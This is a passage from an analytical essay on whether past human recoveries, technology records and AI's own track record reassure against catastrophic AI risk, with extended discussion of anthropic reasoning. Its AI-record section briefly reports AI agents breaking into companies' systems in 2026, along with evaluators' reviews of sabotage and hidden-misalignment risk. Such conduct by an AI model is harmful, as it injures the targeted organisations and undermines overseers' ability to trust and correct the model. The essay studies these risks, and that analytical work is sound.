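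Both calculations also treat the twenty shocks as independent, which they were not. Europe's repeated plague outbreaks, for example, struck many of the same cities, which relied on the same farmland and trade routes to recover. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this: n cases whose outcomes have an average correlation of r count as about n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent cases. With a correlation of 0.2, twenty recoveries count as about four. Laplace's rule then gives a 17% chance that humanity won't recover from the next shock, instead of 4.5%.

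A survival record is least informative when every recovery depended on something that the next shock would remove. If unharmed neighbours sent help after each of the twenty shocks, the record includes no test of recovery without help. For a disaster that struck everywhere at once, Laplace's rule would then give 50%, the same estimate it gives with no record at all.

### Which past cases count?

All of these numbers depend on the choice of reference class, the set of similar past cases we use to estimate the odds of the present one. Philosophers have known since the 19th century that a single event belongs to many reference classes, which can give different odds. For example, our estimate of how long a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons will live depends on whether we compare them with other smokers or other runners.

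The estimate for advanced AI also depends on which past cases are counted. Counting all 154 of the population downturns that Riris and colleagues found, and treating each as a recovery, gives a chance of about 0.6% that the next one is final. If we count states and empires instead, most of them are gone. One could also argue that the closest precedent is the arrival of a more capable competitor, such as *Homo sapiens*, after which the Neanderthals died out. There are very few such cases, and they differ from AI in obvious ways (Neanderthals did not design *Homo sapiens* and could not test them), but a drought is not clearly a better match.

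Statistics can't settle which of these classes to use, because that depends on what made people recover and whether AI would leave it in place. One sensible response is to weight each class by how well it seems to fit. Suppose someone would put the risk from advanced AI at 20% if there were no relevant history, and accepts Laplace's 4.5% if past shocks are a good guide. Their overall estimate falls to about 12% if they think there is an even chance that past shocks are a good guide, but only to 18.5% if they think the chance is one in ten. Most of the disagreement about the resilience argument is about how likely past shocks are to be a good guide, and a longer list of recoveries would do little to change that probability.

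### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom (2019) makes an influential argument that even a flawless record with technology should give us little comfort. In *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls but no black one so far. Bostrom attributes this more to luck than to care, and points out that people can't uninvent a technology.

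Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it has first left the "semi-anarchic default condition", meaning a world with limited policing and limited global government, in which some people would use any weapon they could get. In his best-known illustration, nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make from glass, metal and a battery. Physicists in the 1930s did not know that a bomb would need scarce uranium or plutonium and a huge industrial effort. If bombs had been easy to make, a few people in any city could have destroyed the city, and nobody could have foreseen this from earlier inventions.

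Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. Humanity might well recover from that, so devastation is not always an existential catastrophe. Someone could therefore accept his vulnerable world hypothesis and still believe that humanity is resilient.

A long run of safe draws from the urn is some evidence that black balls are rare, because we would probably have met one by now if they were common. Suppose there have been 1,000 major inventions, all of them safe. Laplace's rule gives the next one about a 0.1% chance of being black, but it also gives an even chance that at least one of the next 1,000 will be. So a civilisation that keeps inventing can still be in danger even if, as the optimists hold, any one invention is probably safe.

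That even chance depends heavily on the rule's assumption that the urn certainly contains some black balls. Suppose we instead start with a 50% chance that it contains none. After 1,000 safe draws, that chance rises to 99.9%, and the chance of a black ball in the next 1,000 falls to about 0.05%. Both calculations use the same record, so optimists and pessimists who argue from the urn mostly disagree about what was in it to begin with.

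The draws from the urn also aren't random, because people tend to invent weak and simple things before powerful and complicated ones. Early draws are therefore a poor guide to later ones, which supports Bostrom's argument. But some inventions make the remaining balls less dangerous. Vaccines and antibiotics, for example, reduce the harm that a new disease could do.

Neither consideration does much to settle how dangerous AI is, because we don't have to judge AI only by the record of earlier technologies. Engineers can study existing systems, and critics have specific reasons for thinking that more powerful ones would be dangerous. The safety of inventions such as the bicycle and the refrigerator doesn't answer those reasons if they are good, and is hardly needed to reject them if they are bad.

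### Is AI's own record reassuring?

The most relevant record should be that of AI itself. El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that this record is reassuring. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would design a better one, which would design a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion". El Louadi argues that sixty years later, nobody has observed such an explosion, an AI with strategic awareness of its own, or a lethal misalignment (a mismatch between an AI's goals and those its developers intended) that engineers could not fix. He concludes that this absence "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism" about a near-term catastrophe.

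He also notes that performance has improved smoothly as developers added computing power. He adds that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, even as yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. The MMLU figures are weak evidence, because gains must shrink as models approach the maximum score of 100%.

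El Louadi is right that the absence of warning signs should lower the estimate. The size of the change depends on how likely the signs would have been if the danger were real. Suppose someone started at 20% and thought a real danger had a 30% chance of producing a warning sign by late 2025. If they saw none, they should lower their estimate to about 15%. If they thought the chance of an early sign was only 5%, they should lower it to 19%. Most people who fear advanced AI expect the danger to come from systems more capable than those of 2025, so they would not have expected many signs yet. For the same reason, the sixty years are much weaker evidence than they seem, since for most of that time no machine could write a coherent page, let alone design its successor.

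A danger could also arrive without the full self-improvement that El Louadi was looking for. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, raised this objection to a similar argument by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research well before automating all of it.

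El Louadi concedes that data up to 2025 don't rule out a later acceleration, and the record has changed since he wrote. In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of real companies. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes these break-ins in a look back at the year since the book of the same name, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases involving its own models. None of these incidents was close to an existential catastrophe, but they weaken an argument based on "none observed".

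Professional evaluators use track records too. When METR (2026) reviewed the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". METR said its confidence rested partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks included an enormous number of conversations, so they are reasonable evidence about harms that would show up often in ordinary use. They are much weaker evidence about rare failures, because all the conversations were with the same model, and a flaw that appears only in unusual conditions might not show up in a million ordinary conversations.

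Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that experience with the company's earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. Like the resilience argument, this infers future safety from a past record, and the inference is weak if the new case differs sharply from the old ones. Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. The company had also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

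METR published its assessment of that claim in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, though only as a best guess and mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

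Why AI models have done no great harm matters more than the fact that they haven't. If they were not yet able to, their record is not evidence that models with that ability will be safe, and it does not indicate when such models will arrive.

Those limits may not last. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The same month, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

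Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can confidently bound the risk even a few months ahead, because AI systems that improve other AI systems might suddenly produce one capable of overpowering states, and nobody knows how likely that is. If she is right, the hazard rate could change within months, and a ceiling on the risk calculated from the past four years would then be out of date.

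## Does the fact that only survivors can look back distort the record?

Survivorship probably doesn't distort the record much, although the worry is reasonable. People can look back only if humanity has survived, so the record would contain no human extinctions whether the past had been safe or very dangerous. If that made the record worthless, the low upper bounds that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put on the risk of natural extinction could reflect luck rather than safety, and the resilience argument would lose the longest of its three records.

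### Funds that drop off the list

Averaging the past twenty years' returns of every investment fund on sale today would overstate how well funds perform, because many funds that did badly have closed or merged and are no longer on the list. This error is called survivorship bias. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) cites an estimate by Elton, Gruber and Blake that it inflates the apparent returns of mutual funds by 1.4% a year. They also found that the error grows as a study covers more years.

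An investor can fix this by tracking down the closed funds. Nobody can do the same for humanity, because a catastrophe that ended our line would have left no one to write it down. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that nobody could find in their own history for this reason. ("Anthropic" refers here to reasoning about the conditions that observers need in order to exist, and has nothing to do with the AI company.)

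### The overconfidence factor

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, tried to calculate how far survivors would underestimate a danger. In their model, a catastrophe such as a supervolcanic eruption happens in a given stretch of time with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. People can look back on that stretch if there was no catastrophe, which has probability 1 − P, or if there was one and they survived it, which has probability PQ. Among those who can look back, the share with a catastrophe in their past is:

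PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This share is smaller than P whenever some catastrophes are fatal. Dividing P by it gives what Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence parameter:

(1 − P + PQ) / Q

In their example, an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years (P = 0.5), and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it (Q = 0.1). Out of 200 planets like ours, eruptions would strike 100, and people would survive on 10 of those. With the 100 planets that had no eruption, that leaves 110 planets where people can look back. Only 10 of the 110, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high.

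The factor grows without limit as Q falls towards zero. If every eruption were fatal, any survivors would find no eruptions in their record, however high P was. For events that would certainly wipe us out, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". Ćirković presented an earlier version of the model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007).

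They expect the bias to affect hazards whose frequency we know mainly from traces on Earth, including asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and giant solar flares. It should matter much less where evidence comes from beyond Earth. For example, astronomers can estimate the chance of a collision with a black hole from what they know about our part of the galaxy, and that knowledge does not depend on Earth having survived.

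Ćirković and colleagues give the example of particle colliders. Some physicists had wondered whether a high-energy collision could set off vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything in its path. Piet Hut and Martin Rees answered in 1983 that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth and the Moon at much higher energies than colliders reach for about 4.5 billion years without causing it. Ćirković and colleagues think this record offers no reassurance, because nobody would be here to observe it if one of those collisions had set off vacuum decay.

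In a short 2005 paper in *Nature*, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom tried to estimate the risk of catastrophe in a way that avoids this bias. They argued that if observers take at least 4.6 billion years to evolve, all observers will find that their planet has lasted that long, even if catastrophes typically sterilise a region of space every thousand years. So they used the date Earth formed rather than the time it has survived. If catastrophes like these were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe had time to strike. Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that such catastrophes are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom estimated, with 95% confidence, that the typical time between them is at least 2.5 billion years.

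The anthropic shadow could even give us more reason to worry about man-made risks. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts the bias and estimates that accounting for it shortens the time Earth can be expected to remain habitable by a factor of 10 to 100, which still leaves millions of years. But he also argues for "anthropic fragility", the idea that a sterilising catastrophe may be long overdue, in which case a surprisingly small human action could trigger it.

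### Jack, Jill and the barking dog

Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the whole correction is a mistake. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) describes a case called Supervolcano, which uses the same P and Q. One person lives in each generation. Before each generation there is a chance P of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack belongs to a late generation. He knows Q but not P, and he can tell from the rocks how often the volcano has erupted. Life must have survived all of those eruptions for Jack to exist. Thomas holds that if the record is long enough, Jack should still believe that P is close to the frequency he observes, just as someone who has flipped a coin many times should believe that the chance of heads is close to the share of heads so far.

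Thomas defends this by changing the coin case in small steps until it becomes Jack's. In one version, Jacob flips a coin of unknown bias while his dog Gemma watches. Each time the coin lands heads, there is a known chance that she barks, but today she stays quiet throughout. If Jacob had not been counting the heads, her silence would suggest that there were few. But he has been counting, so her silence gives him no further information about the coin's bias. If Q is the chance that she ignores any one head, the chance that she stays quiet through 20 heads is Q^20, whatever the bias.

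In the next version, eruptions replace heads and fatal eruptions replace barks. Jill studies Earth's history from Mars, where there is no danger of extinction. She would have been alive to see any fatal eruption on Earth, so none would be hidden from her. Like Jacob, she should trust the frequency she observes.

Jill and Jack both know how often the volcano has erupted, that life on Earth has lasted until now, and that both of them exist. Each also knows which of the two they are, but that has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt. So Jack should reach the same estimate as Jill, even though he could never have observed a fatal eruption and she could. In Thomas's view, what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and whether they could easily have had other evidence makes no difference in itself.

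Thomas thinks the anthropic shadow seems plausible because of a misleading comparison. If Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes, she learns almost nothing about small fish from her catch, provided the size of the holes has nothing to do with the pond. But if someone had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes would be good evidence that there were no small ones. Thomas makes the same point about health. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns little from the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet.

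### One eruption in eleven

The figure of 5.5 is correct as a prediction. If P is 1/2 and Q is 0.1, survivors will on average find eruptions in 1 period out of 11. But Jack already knows the frequency and wants to work out P from it.

Suppose he looks back on 11 periods and finds one eruption. The table compares the hypotheses that P is 1/2 and that P is 1/11, with Q at 0.1 in both.

| What Jack knows | Probability if P = 1/2 | Probability if P = 1/11 | Hypothesis it favours |
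|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39.1% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| There was one eruption, given that life survived | 38.6% | 9.9% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

The middle row shows the effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed. Given that life survived, we should expect one eruption in 11 periods if P = 1/2, but only one in 101 if P = 1/11. But if P was 1/2, life had only a 55% chance of surviving each period, and so a 0.14% chance (0.55^11) of surviving all 11. When Jack uses both facts, the two effects of the shadow cancel out, and he should favour 1/11 over 1/2 by 72 to 1. Someone who flipped a coin 11 times and got one head should favour a 1/11 chance of heads over 1/2 by exactly the same amount.

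Thomas compares the error to base-rate neglect, as when a doctor treats a positive test as near-proof of a disease without considering how rare the disease is. Here, the neglected fact is that long survival already makes a high P very unlikely.

His argument also covers the extreme case in which every eruption is fatal. Jack then finds no eruptions and should conclude that P is close to zero. Zero will probably be an underestimate, but it would also underestimate the chance of heads for a coin that had landed tails a thousand times in a row, and we can explain that without a theory of observers.

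### The blue sky and the two guns

Toby Crisford made much the same argument two years earlier in an online post, *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022). Crisford imagines a planet where catastrophes kill nobody but sometimes turn the sky permanently from blue to green. After a million years, the sky is still blue. People under blue skies will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest, just as survivors do in the 2010 model. But they would be wrong to raise their estimates, because a blue sky is also more likely when catastrophes are rare. Crisford shows that these two effects cancel, and asks why death should be different from a change of colour.

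Crisford uses Russian roulette to test the view that we should never treat our own existence as surprising, because we could not have observed anything else. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and live. If survival tells you nothing, you should not mind switching guns for a second round. But a player who always switches must face the dangerous gun once, so their chance of living through both rounds is about 1 in 1,000. A player who keeps the same gun has about a 50% chance, so an outsider would bet on that player.

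A commenter on the post replied that the sky was a poor analogy, since people can live under a green sky but cannot observe a world in which they are dead. The commenter concluded that we should calculate only with histories that contain us, but later withdrew the argument.

Will Howard raised a similar objection in an online discussion of Thomas's paper started by Rose (2024). He imagined a game in which a player draws balls from a jar and dies if one is red. A player who has survived many draws must choose between drawing once more and accepting a fixed 10% risk of dying. Howard thought survivors who trusted their lucky streak would make a predictable mistake, because only players with lucky streaks get to choose. But when he simulated the game, he found that players did best by treating the streak as ordinary evidence, because long streaks happen mostly to players whose jars contain few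 red balls.

### Does your own existence count as evidence?

Whether we count survival as evidence greatly affects what we can infer about past risk. Suppose humanity has survived ten periods, and the risk of extinction was either 1% in each or 50% in each. The chance of surviving all ten was 90.4% at the lower risk (0.99^10) and about 0.1% at the higher one (0.5^10). If survival counts as evidence, it favours the lower risk by a factor of about 900. If we take survival as given, it is certain under both hypotheses, so the factor is 1.

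Someone who started out equally confident in the two hypotheses would put the risk in the next period at about 1.1% if they counted survival as evidence, and at 25.5% if they did not.

Two well-known rules for reasoning about one's own existence both have strange consequences. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who actually exist. This leads to the doomsday argument, which holds that humanity will probably end fairly soon because it would otherwise be surprising to find ourselves so early in its history. Under the self-indication assumption, you reason as if you were "randomly selected from the set of all possible observers", as *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021) puts it, so your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers. This can make someone almost certain that the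 universe is crowded without any astronomical evidence.

Taylor (2023), in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, found that the anthropic shadow fails under both self-sampling and self-indication. She had expected it to hold under self-sampling only. Her example is the Cold War, which in her model carried either a 99% or a 10% risk of extinction. A billion people live before it and, if humanity survives, another billion live after it. You find yourself living after it.

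Under self-sampling, you reason as if a world were picked according to its probability and then you were picked from the people in it. In every world that survived, half the people live after the Cold War, so your place in history favours neither hypothesis. But only 1% of the high-risk worlds survived, compared with 90% of the low-risk ones, so the odds are 90 to 1 in favour of low risk. Self-indication gives the high-risk hypothesis less weight from the start, because that hypothesis implies fewer people. Discovering that the war is over then shifts the odds less, and the result is the same 90 to 1.

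The two rules can give different answers if there are many inhabited planets. With enough of them, someone would get through ten periods even at a 50% risk, so the fact that someone survived would not be evidence about the risk. This is the best remaining case for the shadow. In Rose's discussion, Lukas Finnveden calculated how large the effect would be in a simple example. Suppose the risk of extinction after the first year is either 50% or 10%, with even odds, and you are alive in the second year. With one planet, both rules lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 36%, the same change that a dry day would justify if these were chances of rain. With two planets, self-indication still gives 36%, but self-sampling gives 38.5%. Finnveden thought that adding more planets would never make the gap very large. Another contributor, trammell, attributed the gap to the doomsday argument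 rather than to any shadow over the past.

To keep the probability at 50%, you would need a rule that fixes when you live before it picks a world. That is self-sampling from a very narrow group, the observers who have reached the same stage of history as you. Crisford found that the anthropic shadow arises only if there are many planets and you sample from a group like this, and he could not see how to define "the same stage" for aliens. In trammell's view, nobody defends such a rule.

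Thomas prefers not to rely on either assumption. He thinks people should match their confidence to the known chances in ordinary situations, and should not have to work out how a coin flip will affect the world's population before betting on it. He expects this step to be controversial. A firm believer in self-sampling could reject it but would still have to accept most of his conclusion, because survival also counts as evidence of low risk under self-sampling with any ordinary group.

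The foundations of this kind of reasoning are still unsettled. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a rule that multiplies the chance that a particular person exists by the chance of being that person rather than someone else. In the example with ten periods, their rule also favours the lower risk by about 900 to 1 if every history that lasts ten periods contains the same number of people. They argue that the choice of comparison group makes no real difference if the group is large enough for the question. A group that leaves out everyone who lived earlier is probably too small for a question about how long worlds last. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) also rejects the idea that selection makes our existence uninformative. It argues that selection explains why nobody observes a lifeless world, but not why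 any world has life.

Some people still believe in the anthropic shadow. *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (akarlin, 2025) applies it to world politics, and a reader replied that this was belief in magic under a new name.

### Four ways to become an observer

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took the possibility of bias seriously and tested how much it could change their ceilings. Early humans could not date fossils, so they assume that our species had to pass some further step, such as language, writing or science, before it could study its own record. They call this "observerhood" and model its arrival in four ways:

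- as a single chance event that is equally likely in any year
- as a single event that becomes more likely over time, perhaps because populations grow
- as a series of chance events that must happen in order
- as something that takes a fixed amount of time

In the model with a single, equally likely event, the correction is small however rare the event is. Even if the event would normally take longer than the age of the universe to occur, the ceiling of 1 in 87,000 a year rises only to roughly 1 in 50,000, and the stricter ceiling of 1 in 14,000 rises to 1 in 12,000.

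The correction stays small because survivors of a very dangerous world would have had to become observers quickly. Suppose a species typically lasts 1,000 years and observers typically take a million years to appear. The few species that produced observers would have done so within about 1,000 years, so their scientists would look back on a short history. Ours look back on 200,000 years, which is evidence against a world like that. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of a record as long as ours is 1 in 500 million. In this model, selection can make that record at most 21 times more likely, so it would still be extremely surprising.

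The exception is the model with a fixed time. If science could not appear until a species was 195,000 years old, all observers would find a record at least that long, and only the last 5,000 years would count as evidence. The ceiling would then rise to about 1 in 2,200 a year. If the fixed time were the full 200,000 years, there would be no ceiling. The models with increasing chances or many steps give almost the same result if they make early observers nearly impossible.

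Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find it implausible that no group of humans could have developed science unusually early. Someone who thinks the extinction risk was high must already believe that humanity survived odds of one in hundreds of millions, so it would be odd for them to rule out an equally unlikely early development of science. Archaeological evidence also suggests that the timing wasn't fixed. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, about 45,000 years ago.

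Thomas objects to making even the small correction. The four models assume that humans became observers before dying out, and count only our species' age as further evidence about the extinction rate. But members of a short-lived species would probably not have become observers, so the fact that we did is also evidence of low risk. If we include it, the probability of everything we know is the chance of surviving t years, e^(−μt), multiplied by the chance of becoming an observer within that time. The second chance doesn't depend on μ, so it cancels when we compare extinction rates, and the original ceilings return, even if becoming an observer takes a fixed time.

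Thomas makes the same criticism of Tegmark and Bostrom, whose method ignores the fact that vacuum decay has not reached us in 13.7 billion years. He uses that fact to raise their minimum of 2.5 billion years between such events to 4.5 billion.

For natural extinction, the disagreement changes the upper limit on risk by less than a factor of two, unless one believes in a nearly fixed timetable. Thomas would leave the limit at 1 in 87,000 a year, and the correction would raise it.

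We can also check for distortion by looking at near misses. Survivorship hides only catastrophes that left no observers, and most dangers that can kill everyone will more often kill only some people. Taylor reports Michael Vassar's point that if the risk of nuclear war were high, we should expect to find ourselves living after one, because people would usually survive and rebuild. The supervolcanic eruption of 74,000 years ago provides a similar test. If humans had survived it only by luck, other animals should have suffered badly too, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite genetic evidence that most great apes did not go through a population crash at the time. Eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans are possible exceptions.

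### Dangers that were not there

This bias affects the record of collapses and recoveries even less. We know that the Norse settlements in Greenland died out because people elsewhere survived to study them. Only a disaster that reached everyone could be missing from the record in the way extinction would be.

Even with the bias removed, the record does not cover new dangers. In the example with ten periods, survival favours a low risk by about 900 to 1 only if the danger was present in all ten. If the danger first appears in the eleventh, the ratio is 1, so surviving the first ten favours neither a low nor a high risk, even for Jill on Mars.

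Ćirković and colleagues similarly noted in 2010 that deep history rarely provides statistics about man-made hazards, including AI. They made an exception for vacuum decay, because the same experiment had been occurring in nature for billions of years. There has been no such natural experiment with advanced AI.

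## Do recoveries from earlier technologies carry over to AI?

Past recoveries from disruptive technologies are good evidence about many of the harms AI could do, such as fraud, accidents and lost jobs, but poor evidence about extinction or permanent disempowerment. People made earlier technologies safer mostly by learning from failures, which works only if someone can still fix the problem afterward.

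Recoveries from earlier technologies are the third kind of evidence for the resilience argument, after the survival of the species and the rebuilding of civilisations. They are more relevant to AI than the other two, because AI seems to have more in common with an earlier technology such as the power loom than with a plague.

### Spinners and weavers

The mechanisation of the British cotton industry began well for many workers. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). By about 1795, machines had cut this to 300 hours. Some spinners lost their work, but cheap yarn created so much demand for cloth that they could become handloom weavers, who prospered. Many economists of the time concluded that new machinery would always be this painless.

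As the power loom spread, average weekly pay for handloom weavers fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, and their real wages more than halved. A parliamentary committee found that a weaver's weekly income bought an average of 281 pounds of basic foods around 1800, but only 103 pounds two decades later. Few weavers had other work to move to. In 1820, weaving factories employed only about 11,000 people, while 240,000 still worked at handlooms.

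Those economists had also made a small resilience argument. Their evidence was accurate and came from the same industry, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it about the next machine. Displaced spinners could move into a neighbouring trade that machines had not reached, while displaced weavers had no such trade.

Wages across the whole economy also lagged. Allen (2009) calculates in *Engels' pause* that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. He argues that new machines raised the demand for capital, so profits rose first. Owners reinvested those profits, and by mid-century there was enough capital for wages to grow along with output.

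*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) uses newer estimates and finds a much smaller gap between output per worker and real earnings. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose by 15.9% and real earnings by 11.6%. The gap widened after 1820 but was small again by 1850, and labour's share of national income hardly changed. Crafts thinks wages grew slowly mainly because productivity grew slowly, at a little under 0.4% a year before 1830. The population was also growing fast enough that wages would have fallen by about a quarter in earlier centuries.

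On Crafts's figures, machines did not replace labour rapidly during the industrial revolution. If he is right, the period is a weak precedent for AI, because it can't show how badly workers lose from rapid replacement or whether they recover.

The recovery also depended on conditions that AI might change. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that new kinds of jobs became widespread only after about 1850. Before 1832, fewer than 10% of British men could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain as a group. Later generations won both rights, along with laws on factory hours and safety. They had leverage partly because employers needed their labor. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which Acemoglu and Johnson direct, warns in a summary that workers will again need political and bargaining power to share in the gains from AI.

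That leverage could be harder to get if AI can do most of the work. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, then changed his mind within two years, probably because of what was happening to the weavers. He wrote in an 1821 letter that if machines could do all the work, there would be "no demand for labor". Advanced AI would come much closer to that than any machine of his day.

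### Deaths per mile

Cars are a more encouraging case. FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2025), a table from the American highway agency, covers every year from 1900 to 2023. These are some of its figures:

| Year | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 2.6 | 1,174 | 45.33 |
| 1937 | 270 | 37,819 | 14.00 |
| 1966 | 926 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
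| 1972 | 1,260 | 55,600 | 4.41 |
| 2023 | 3,247 | 40,901 | 1.26 |

At the 1909 death rate per mile, Americans' driving in 2023 would have killed about 1.5 million people. The rate has fallen further since 2023, to 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) from NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator. Better roads, driving tests, seat belts, stronger car bodies and laws against drunk driving all helped. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports growing evidence that newer safety technology is making the roads safer still.

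Driving became safer per mile long before annual road deaths began to fall. Between 1909 and 1972, deaths per mile fell by 90%, but Americans drove nearly 500 times as far, so annual deaths rose 47-fold. The same could happen with AI. If AI systems became ten times safer per task but did a hundred times as many tasks, they would cause ten times as many accidents.

Many people also died while the country learned these lessons. The annual figures add up to about four million deaths, about 1.5 million of them before 1966, when Congress gave the federal government the power to set safety standards for new cars. The country could keep learning despite these deaths because each crash killed only a few people, and everyone else could still study it.

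### A harm that nobody could see

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, did damage that people could not see. They seemed unusually safe because most of them do not burn or poison people. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light (Rowland 1995, *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*). British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in September 1987 countries adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out the chemicals.

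The treaty worked, but slowly. According to the World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica if current policies continue. The Antarctic recovery would come 92 years after the first warning. A single year can look better or worse than the long-term trend. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA (2026), the American weather and oceans agency, attributes the greater loss to the weather and considers the long-term recovery still on track.

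Ozone depletion differs from road safety because there were no small accidents to learn from. Owners of spray cans couldn't see the harm the cans were doing. A few chemists discovered the danger through theory, and governments acted before most of the potential harm had occurred.

Luck also helped. Paul Crutzen, who shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Rowland and Molina, thought humanity had been "very lucky" and that things "could have been far worse", according to the abstract of a lecture listed as *Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1995*. Bromine destroys ozone much more efficiently than the chlorine in CFCs, so if industry had built the same products around bromine, severe damage could have occurred before anyone knew to look for it.

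### How many failures can we afford?

Trial and error made cars safer because failures were frequent, visible and small. Engineers could examine a wreck, change the design and see whether the next year's figures improved. Something similar happened in the cotton towns, where workers protested and investigators documented the misery, although lawmakers took much longer to respond. Even with ozone depletion, people had time to correct the mistake after they found it.

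A simple model shows when this method is safe. Suppose it takes n failures to learn how to make a technology safe, and each failure has a probability f of being final, meaning that nobody can correct it afterwards. If f stays the same throughout, the chance of getting through all n failures is:

(1 − f)ⁿ

If engineers have to learn from 100 failures, and each has a 0.1% chance of being final, the chance of getting through all of them is about 90%. If each has a 1% chance of being final, that drops to about 37%. At the 1% risk, learning the same lessons from only ten failures would bring the chance back to about 90%.

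People could learn so much from car crashes because the chance that any one of them would end civilisation was effectively zero. If each of the four million deaths on American roads had carried even a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, civilisation would have had only about a 2% chance of surviving them all. The history of road safety therefore shows how well people learn when failures are survivable, but it provides no evidence about what share of AI failures would be survivable.

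### Which harms from AI fit the pattern?

AI-enabled fraud fits this pattern well. A criminal who clones a daughter's voice may take her family's savings, which is a disaster for them but not for society. Banks and police see many such cases, so they can find similarities and change how they verify callers. Ordinary accidents also fit, such as a wrong diagnosis or a delivery robot hitting a pedestrian. Regulators can investigate these much as they investigate crashes, if companies report them.

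Job losses are visible and don't threaten the species, but the history of the handloom weavers shows that a society can recover even when the people who bore the loss do not. Many weavers died before wages caught up. The record gives good reason to expect that unemployment won't cause extinction, but much weaker reason to expect a quick or fair adjustment.

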